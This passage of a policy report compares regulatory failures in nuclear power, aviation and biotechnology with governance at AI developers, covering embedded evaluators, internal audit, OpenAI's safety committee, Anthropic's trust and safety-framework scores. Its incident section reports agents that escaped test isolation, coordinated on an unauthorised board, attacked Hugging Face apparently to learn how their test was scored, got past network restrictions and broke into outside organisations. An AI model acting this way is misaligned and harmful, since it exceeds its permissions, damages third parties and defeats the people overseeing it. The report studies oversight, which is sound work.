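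These resident inspectors had excellent access but did not understand what they saw, though other people at the NRC might have. Tests had shown that leaking boric acid could corrode steel at about four inches a year, but the inspectors had no reason to report things they considered unimportant, and few of their colleagues knew about the tests.

The plant's good reputation made this worse. GAO found that the NRC regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer and so inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The post of senior engineer for the plant was empty for about 19 months between 1997 and 2000. New rules from 2000 also kept minor problems, including leaks below the limit, out of inspection reports.

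The NRC had one more chance in 2001, when another plant discovered dangerous cracks in its nozzles and the agency asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant stopped for refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO's consultants thought the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted. In 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control room staff asleep in 1987.

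The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that the event was preventable and that the agency had accepted the industry's view of nozzle cracks without verifying key assumptions. INPO, the industry's self-regulator, also missed the corrosion.

The NRC told GAO that it had to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. This is reasonable, given that in 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the agency. But the inspectors already had enough accurate information to be alarmed.

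### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the government inspectors at Davis-Besse, many of the people who check aircraft for the US government work for the manufacturer. When a regulator lets a company's own employees do checks on its behalf, this is called delegation. Since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has approved designs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At the time of the 737 MAX the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

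Two almost new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The US House transportation committee reconstructed Boeing's and the FAA's decisions in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing recognised that such a delay could be catastrophic but did not tell the FAA. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

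Some of the delegated employees knew of problems with MCAS but didn't pass them on. The committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had the knowledge and the access that government inspectors usually lack, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

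The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the software. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after most other major regulators had done so.

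Delegation has a better record than the MAX suggests. The FAA and its predecessors used it for decades while flying became far safer, and American passenger airlines had only one passenger death in an accident between March 2009 and the end of 2018. No agency could hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law Congress passed in December 2020 kept delegation but limited it in three main ways. The FAA must now approve each member of the unit, managers face penalties for interfering with them, and the agency must examine new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate them.

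The reforms have not removed the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's managers had fewer opportunities to interfere than before but could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said the FAA's audits had missed repeated faults of the same kind.

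In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX, despite that member's view that it did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month the agency let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This arrangement could be informative because the agency can compare the faults each group finds on the same production line.

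An AI agency with few specialists would also be tempted to delegate safety checks. Judging by the 737 MAX case, it should at least control the pay and dismissal of anyone who checks a model on its behalf, and check anything new itself. Because so much about frontier models is new, the agency could have to do most of the checks itself.

### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulators yielded to their industry less openly than the FAA, which delegated work to Boeing under published rules. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's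 owner, TEPCO.

The commission found that TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant could cut off all its power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this and did not order it to act. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

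The habit went back to at least the early 1990s, when a government safety commission considered whether its rules should cover a long loss of power. The commission asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why the rules didn't need to cover it.

The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. It knew less than the companies did and so depended on them, as Nolan McCarty's theory of capture would predict. Few accusations of capture meet the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set, but this one comes close. The commission identified what safety required and showed how policy fell short. It also found a motive in the utilities' fear that stricter rules would help people suing them or force them to close reactors.

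In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa attributed the disaster partly to Japanese habits of obedience and loyalty to the group. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. He has a good case, since an agency inside a ministry with the opposite goal could go wrong in any country. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, cited Fukushima and the plant's "self-inspections" as a warning to the United States.

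Japan created a new nuclear regulator outside the ministry in 2012 and restricted its staff from returning to departments that promote nuclear power. CAISI, the American body that tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

### Recombinant DNA

Oversight of recombinant DNA research started differently, with scientists who warned about their own work. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, in case they created dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, set up an expert committee to write safety rules. The NIH issued the rules in 1976, banning the most worrying experiments and requiring stronger containment for riskier ones.

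The committee's first members were scientists, many from closely related fields. Critics complained that researchers were writing rules for themselves, and that the NIH was regulating work it also promoted, much as Japan's industry ministry did with nuclear power. The committee soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it and gave more seats to people from fields such as law, public policy and public health. The committee met in public, so outsiders could hear the scientists disagree.

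Each institution that receives NIH money for such research has a local biosafety committee below the national one. The local committee must now have at least five members, including two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. It reviews experiments and can refuse approval, but it sends some of the riskiest proposals to the NIH, so a small group of reviewers close to the work doesn't have to decide the hardest questions alone.

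The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, which was a serious threat to academic scientists. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. But private companies with no NIH money followed the rules only if they chose to.

The committees also depended on what researchers told them. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the NIH asked for past reports from trials that used the same kind of virus. It learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 to the NIH as the rules required. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked the local committees for their minutes and found that some rarely met.

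These laboratories caused no epidemic, but the committees deserve little credit for that. By about 1980 most biologists had concluded that the early fears were exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed the rules in stages. That flexibility may be the best argument for the system, since researchers had less reason to resist strict rules that could be loosened as evidence arrived. Nobody knows how the committees would have coped if the fears had proved justified when a whole industry already depended on the technique.

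### How often oversight fails

The table applies the four tests to the overseers in each case.

| | Independence | Competence | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Met, despite pressure | Met | Failed: most trials unknown to the FDA | Met |
| Davis-Besse | Weakened by trust in the owner | Failed on site | Met | Held, but the NRC compromised |
| 737 MAX | Failed in the delegated unit | Strong at Boeing, weaker at the FAA | Strong at Boeing, failed at the FAA | Held, but used late |
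| Fukushima | Failed | Failed | Partly met: the regulator knew of the danger | Held, but not used |
| Recombinant DNA | Mixed | Met | Weak: relied on researchers' reports | Strong over grant holders only |

In the Davis-Besse, Fukushima and MAX cases, the regulator had enough legal authority but failed for other reasons. These cases don't show that authority matters less than the other tests. Inquiries examine regulators that had a duty to act, so industries with no regulator rarely appear in this kind of evidence.

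The cases also can't show how often oversight fails, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but not into years when inspectors did their job. If two of one country's ten overseers fail and five of another's 100 do, the second country will have more inquiries, even though its failure rate is a quarter of the first's.

Thalidomide is a rare case in which we know what harm the FDA prevented, because dozens of other countries sold the drug and their hospitals recorded the birth defects it caused. If every country had refused it, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, would have looked like an official who delayed a popular product on theoretical grounds. People would probably see an AI agency the same way if it blocked a dangerous model before anyone used it.

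Excessive caution does harm that is hard to see, because deaths caused by a drug's delay are not usually investigated. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the drug law passed after thalidomide more than halved the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Later researchers blamed the law for only part of the decline, because fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

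Hindsight also distorts the cases. The four warning signs at Davis-Besse look more obvious listed together than they would have at the time. According to GAO, a typical plant produces several hundred reports a month about conditions that need attention, and an inspector has time to follow up only some of them.

### How resident inspection works

Despite Davis-Besse, resident inspection is the closest established model for placing reviewers inside an AI developer. The NRC began stationing inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and now usually has two at each plant.

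The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors are permanently stationed at nuclear plants. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) calls them the agency's "eyes and ears" and notes that they live in the communities around the plants. They see how the plants run on ordinary days, which a visiting team can't do if the company has had weeks to prepare.

NRC regulations also entitle inspectors to go wherever regular employees can go, subject to the same security and safety rules. The company must provide an office, and its staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

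Resident inspectors must leave their posts after a limited time because people who work side by side for years tend to become friends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the limit from seven years to ten in September 2025 because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). *Change Notice 26-028* (NRC, 2026) applied the same limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities. To protect their objectivity, NRC guidance also requires these inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site (NRC, 2026).

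A longer stay gives residents more time to learn the plant, but it is a risky way to solve a staffing problem. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had already investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' assignments and objectivity. When the NRC reviewed its own performance in 2025, it gave its worst rating, red, to the measure of residents' objectivity through varied experience. It blamed a government shutdown and expected the rating to recover.

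The last part of the design is a group of specialists based elsewhere, because resident inspectors are generalists and no two people can be expert in metallurgy, electrical systems and radiation. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) tells inspectors to consult regional risk analysts when they need help deciding what to examine. Teams of specialists also visit the plants.

In 2026 the NRC began to cut this part, announcing changes that it estimates will reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. According to NRC material on the changes, both resident inspectors will stay at each plant, but some regional team inspections will become smaller or less frequent. A specialist engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year, according to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. FedScoop's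 *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that one of the agency's commissioners told senators it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Many of those who left were senior experts.

The NRC justifies the lighter inspections by citing the industry's consistently strong performance, and since 2002 it has trained inspectors to recognise acid corrosion. But Davis-Besse also had a good record, and its resident inspectors were there every day without understanding what they were seeing. The agency also expects to document fewer findings of very low significance, which is how the leaks at Davis-Besse disappeared from its reports after 2000.

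### Placing reviewers inside an AI developer

A nuclear reactor stands in one place, while an AI developer may train and run models in several distant data centres. An evaluator embedded at the company needs a desk there, because worried employees are more likely to talk to someone they know, and an account on the systems that record what models do. Software could then search all the logs, whereas a nuclear inspector can look at only a sample of the plant. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining automated monitoring with deeper periodic reviews and extra reviews after serious incidents.

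Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have a legal right of access, while AI evaluators mostly get theirs by contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of AI assessments. They want auditors to see training processes, records of decisions and the inner workings of models, and to interview staff. They would show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement should cover only trade secrets, because an evaluator who had to keep evidence of danger confidential would be unable to warn anyone.

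Industry funding need not compromise oversight. In the 2004 financial year, the companies that the NRC regulated paid about $546 million of its $626 million budget through fees, according to GAO. But the agency imposed the fees and employed the inspectors, so FirstEnergy could not have punished a critical report by cancelling a contract, as an AI developer that hires its own embedded evaluators could.

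Rotation would be harder in AI. When GAO reported, the United States had reactors at 65 locations, so a resident inspector could easily move to another site, and the owners seldom minded what the inspector had learned at the last one. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each would object to a reviewer who came straight from a rival with that rival's secrets. Waiting periods would help protect those secrets but keep scarce experts idle. It might be better to move reviewers from a company to a central team for a year or two, where they could advise their replacements.

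That central team would be the most valuable thing to copy. A generalist inside a developer can't be an expert in hacking, biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models. Like the residents at Davis-Besse, the OpenAI engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. Embedded evaluators should therefore report small oddities even when they see no danger in them. Specialists who receive reports from every developer could notice the same odd behaviour at three of them, which no single company could discover by itself.

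Someone also has to act on what the reviewers find. A resident inspector who sees a serious fault can call an agency with the power to close the plant, although the agency may hesitate, as it did at Davis-Besse. An embedded evaluator in the United States can complain to the developer's managers or board but has no AI regulator to call.

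## The record of internal governance at AI companies

How a developer's managers and board respond to an evaluator's complaint depends on how the company governs itself. AI companies stopped several projects in 2026, but usually after something had gone wrong.

### From the safety team to the board

A safety framework normally explains how a warning should reach the people who decide on a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the main steps at OpenAI:

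1. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities and write a capabilities report. A second report covers the safeguards they plan to use.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads both reports, judges how much risk would remain and recommends what to do.
3. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to go ahead, and may do so without the group.
4. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can demand information and reverse the decision.

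The third step is the weak point, because executives in a hurry can leave the advisers out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. The institute also couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement.

Anthropic relies more on one person. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" received the reports and then shared their decision with the board. The officer approved training and release decisions and also oversaw whether the company followed the policy. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or check them. Doing both well is hard because an officer who approved a release has a reason not to find fault with it later.

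Most large companies in other industries also have internal auditors. They work for the company but report directly to the board, so a manager can't easily bury their criticism. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three things that such auditors could examine at an AI developer:

- **The models.** Auditors check whether the tests for dangerous abilities work and whether the safeguards block harmful requests. This takes scarce specialists, and the results soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.
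- **The systems around the models.** These include access controls, logs, monitoring and plans for responding to incidents. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills.
- **The decisions.** Auditors look at who can approve a release, who can override a warning and whether the board hears about it. This costs least and stays valid longest.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, under a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed.

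They also point out that auditing can conflict with security. An auditor who can read the code and logs will notice more, but each extra person with that access increases the risk of a leak. They suggest limits on access like those Brundage and colleagues propose for outside auditors.

The internal team that the White House Accord requires would do much of this work. If the team also designs fixes for the faults it finds, it will be judging its own work at the next audit.

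### OpenAI's safety committee

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one of the strongest internal bodies at any AI company. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024 and named four members. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

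The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the change. One condition was that the committee would stay within the non-profit foundation that controls the company and would have the power to halt a release even if the model was within OpenAI's own risk limits. Kolter was to sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

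OpenAI would find it harder to drop a condition it agreed with two state attorneys general than to rewrite its safety framework, which it can do at any time. The committee still depends on the company for information. It meets only occasionally, while the executives and staff who prepare its papers work on the models every day.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, above its board. The trust owns a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic explained in July that the trustees own no equity in the company and are paid only for their time. They choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company.

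The trust has seats for five people. By late October 2026 it had four members:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, whose appointment CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported on 21 October

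This list comes from UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which also reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was still a trustee in July but is not on the list.

The trustees advise the company on major decisions about risk, but they can't block a release themselves. They can't dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust have been a majority of the seven-member board since the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

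The seven founders have a great deal of power too. A company they own together holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and on the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, everyone who buys ordinary shares will split the remaining 49.9 per cent. This majority helps the founders resist investors who might want Anthropic to spend less on safety, but also those who think the founders are being reckless.

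Whether the trust could prevail in a dispute with the founders is less clear. In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from a close reading of the new filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

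He has a point about the trustees' backgrounds. They know about health, security, economics and physics, but none of the four is best known for work on AI safety, so they will probably need help interpreting the company's test results. The board's new safety and risk committee has a similar gap. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them.

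The same article notes that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, whose members would otherwise have to be independent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put growing pressure on the whole structure. Anthropic held the sale in November, so the trust has yet to face a serious dispute with public shareholders.

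### Scores for the written policies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of what companies promise. They scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale runs from 0 per cent, when a framework doesn't mention a practice, to 100 per cent, when it could hardly be better. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

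Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear companies have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median company scored 20 per cent. AI companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use.

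Independent oversight was especially weak. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent for having a board committee that oversees risk, but the other ten companies scored 25 per cent or less. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 per cent. Eight scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk.

The table compares these results with the Future of Life Institute's governance grades from July 2026 for the five companies in both studies.

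| | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Executive risk officer | Framework overall | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 34% | B |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 20% | C- |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 16% | F |

The first four columns are somewhat out of date. Anthropic has since set up its board committee, which should raise its score, and rewritten its safety policy, which might lower it.

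The scores also measure promises, and companies don't always keep them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft limits for hacking, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, left the limits out. A careful company might also score low because it writes little down.

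California's SB 53 may encourage AI companies to make vaguer commitments, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Many commitments are already worded so loosely that they are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often say they "may consider" a step, or will take it "as appropriate", even for steps as important as pausing development.

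SaferAI also helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, to write its framework, and then ranked it third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were too generous. They assessed only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well by promising an annual audit and then hiring an incompetent auditor.

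The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

These grades call for some caution. Two of the indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the governance grade is a poor measure of boards or audits. The experts stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the most serious known failure of internal controls at an AI company.

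### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and thought it had isolated them. METR, a non-profit evaluator that later investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored.

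Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company realised only four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

OpenAI had the access that outside overseers lack, but it didn't act in time on the traffic its engineers saw in May or on the reported warnings from its staff. An internal auditor who checked the systems around the models might have asked whether the isolation worked and whether anyone was reading the agents' messages. OpenAI's framework had scored zero for internal audit in the earlier study.

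OpenAI responded by tightening its controls, suspending some training and promising to rewrite its safety rules. These measures didn't prevent another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and disclosed the problem within days, faster than it had disclosed the earlier failure. The second failure was much less harmful, but it happened two months after the company had learned how its agents could behave.

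Anthropic's controls failed too. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April, during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It deserves credit for publishing these cases, but outsiders learned of the earliest more than three months after it happened.

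Both companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities when the harm occurred. Companies are supposed to run such tests under safety frameworks, but a framework focused on whether a model is safe to release can overlook the danger of the test itself. Auditors should therefore examine the testing arrangements before a company gives a powerful model hacking tools.

### What the companies stopped

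The incidents led to an unusual number of pauses. The table lists the main ones, from the companies' own announcements and press reports.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its model Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | An assessment that Astra might have reached a "critical" level of ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training aimed at release, and its largest planned training run, which waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
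| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | The break-ins during its own tests |
| About 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | The agent that got past the network restriction |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its permitted tasks |

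Three of the five stops directly followed an incident. The Associated Press attributes the late September pause to different, earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The other two stops followed the company's own assessment of a model. They are the best evidence in the table for internal governance, because OpenAI acted on a warning before the model had caused the harm the company feared. But both came within eleven weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's managers had strong reasons to be careful, so nobody can say whether they would have made the same decisions in June.

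In the spring of 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic had a model called Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and restricted access, although it could have sold the model widely. It released a version with more safeguards to the public in June. But restricting a release doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, and a later Mythos model was among those that broke into outside organisations during tests.

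These decisions probably cost the companies a good deal. Two weeks is a long time in an industry where a competitor may release a better model any month, and OpenAI had already planned the October launch. OpenAI gave up money for safety several times in two months, which is evidence against the view that AI companies will never do so. It may have feared something more expensive, such as a lawsuit, a new law or another attack on a well-known company. That fear would still be a useful motive, but it would weaken as memories of the attack faded.

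The stops were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August, ten days after the announcement. On 1 September it judged that Astra had indeed reached the critical level for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on what they could ask it to do. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so shelving the earlier version delayed the next Astra by only weeks. A short delay may be enough to fix a fault, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing what OpenAI changed.

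The executives of both companies publicly supported greater caution during these weeks, so the pauses aren't evidence that a safety team or a committee can stop an executive who disagrees. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has publicly overruled its company's leaders on a release. OpenAI's committee may have insisted on some of these decisions in private, or the executives may have made them and told the committee afterwards. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the committee's decisions with trade secrets removed.

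Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, though he was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

### Safeguards that gave way

OpenAI's board once overruled the chief executive, and the result discouraged anyone who hoped to try it again. On 17 November 2023, four directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so, but almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them with job offers from Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

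The dismissal was an imperfect test of safety oversight. A law firm that reviewed it concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it, and the directors explained themselves so poorly that even sympathetic employees had little reason to support them. But the episode showed that a board's authority depends on employees who can quit. Many of OpenAI's employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because the company had been arranging a sale of staff shares.

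Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could take their knowledge elsewhere, and employees with valuable shares might follow them. The trust would be in a stronger position if it had already said publicly what would lead it to act, so that employees could see whether it was following its own rules.

A company can also weaken a safeguard without any confrontation. Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if it couldn't make a more capable model safe enough. The version that took effect that day no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Under the old policy, the board had to approve changes and consult the trust. If Anthropic followed those rules, the two bodies best placed to protect the pledge took part in removing it, or at least didn't prevent it.

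Anthropic's filing to investors shows that the company is still responding to the collective action problem that Thomas describes. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic already let the companies take competitors' practices into account. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them.

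Anthropic then paused some of its training in August, six months after dropping the pledge. OpenAI had a written commitment to halt work at critical levels of ability, but this did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The pledges may matter less than their critics think. But the August pauses lasted only weeks. The pledge concerned a harder case, which no company has yet faced in public, where a company can't find a way to make its best model safe and has to keep waiting while competitors overtake it.

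### Staff who object

Employees often know about a fault before any committee does. Some have warned outsiders, and they have usually suffered for it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements.

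Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

California has since filled part of that gap. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who notices strange network traffic may have to rely on the older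 laws.

Companies' whistleblowing policies vary widely. Stelling and colleagues gave both G42 and Anthropic a score of 90 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up. Anthropic's policy let employees report breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation and sent complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. It also ruled out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written policy reasonable but says that Meta has undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

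A good channel for warnings is of little use if managers don't believe them, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. Resigning attracts more attention, but the employee loses access and usually remains bound by confidentiality duties. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he warned that AI could kill everyone. Such a general warning may influence public debate, but it doesn't give an overseer a specific log to read or test to repeat.

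Employees would be more useful to overseers if they could report concerns without losing their jobs, and if the person they told could check their claims. SB 53 lets safety staff take a concern to California's attorney general, who can demand documents but has few AI specialists. An evaluator embedded in the company would have the AI expertise but not the power to demand documents, so a company that wants warnings to reach someone competent could give its employees an explicit right to talk to both.

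## The record of outside evaluators, auditors and oversight boards in AI

Outside evaluators usually test models, so they have had little chance to hear from a developer's employees. In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic promised them access close to what employees have, but OpenAI's first contracts offer much less.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

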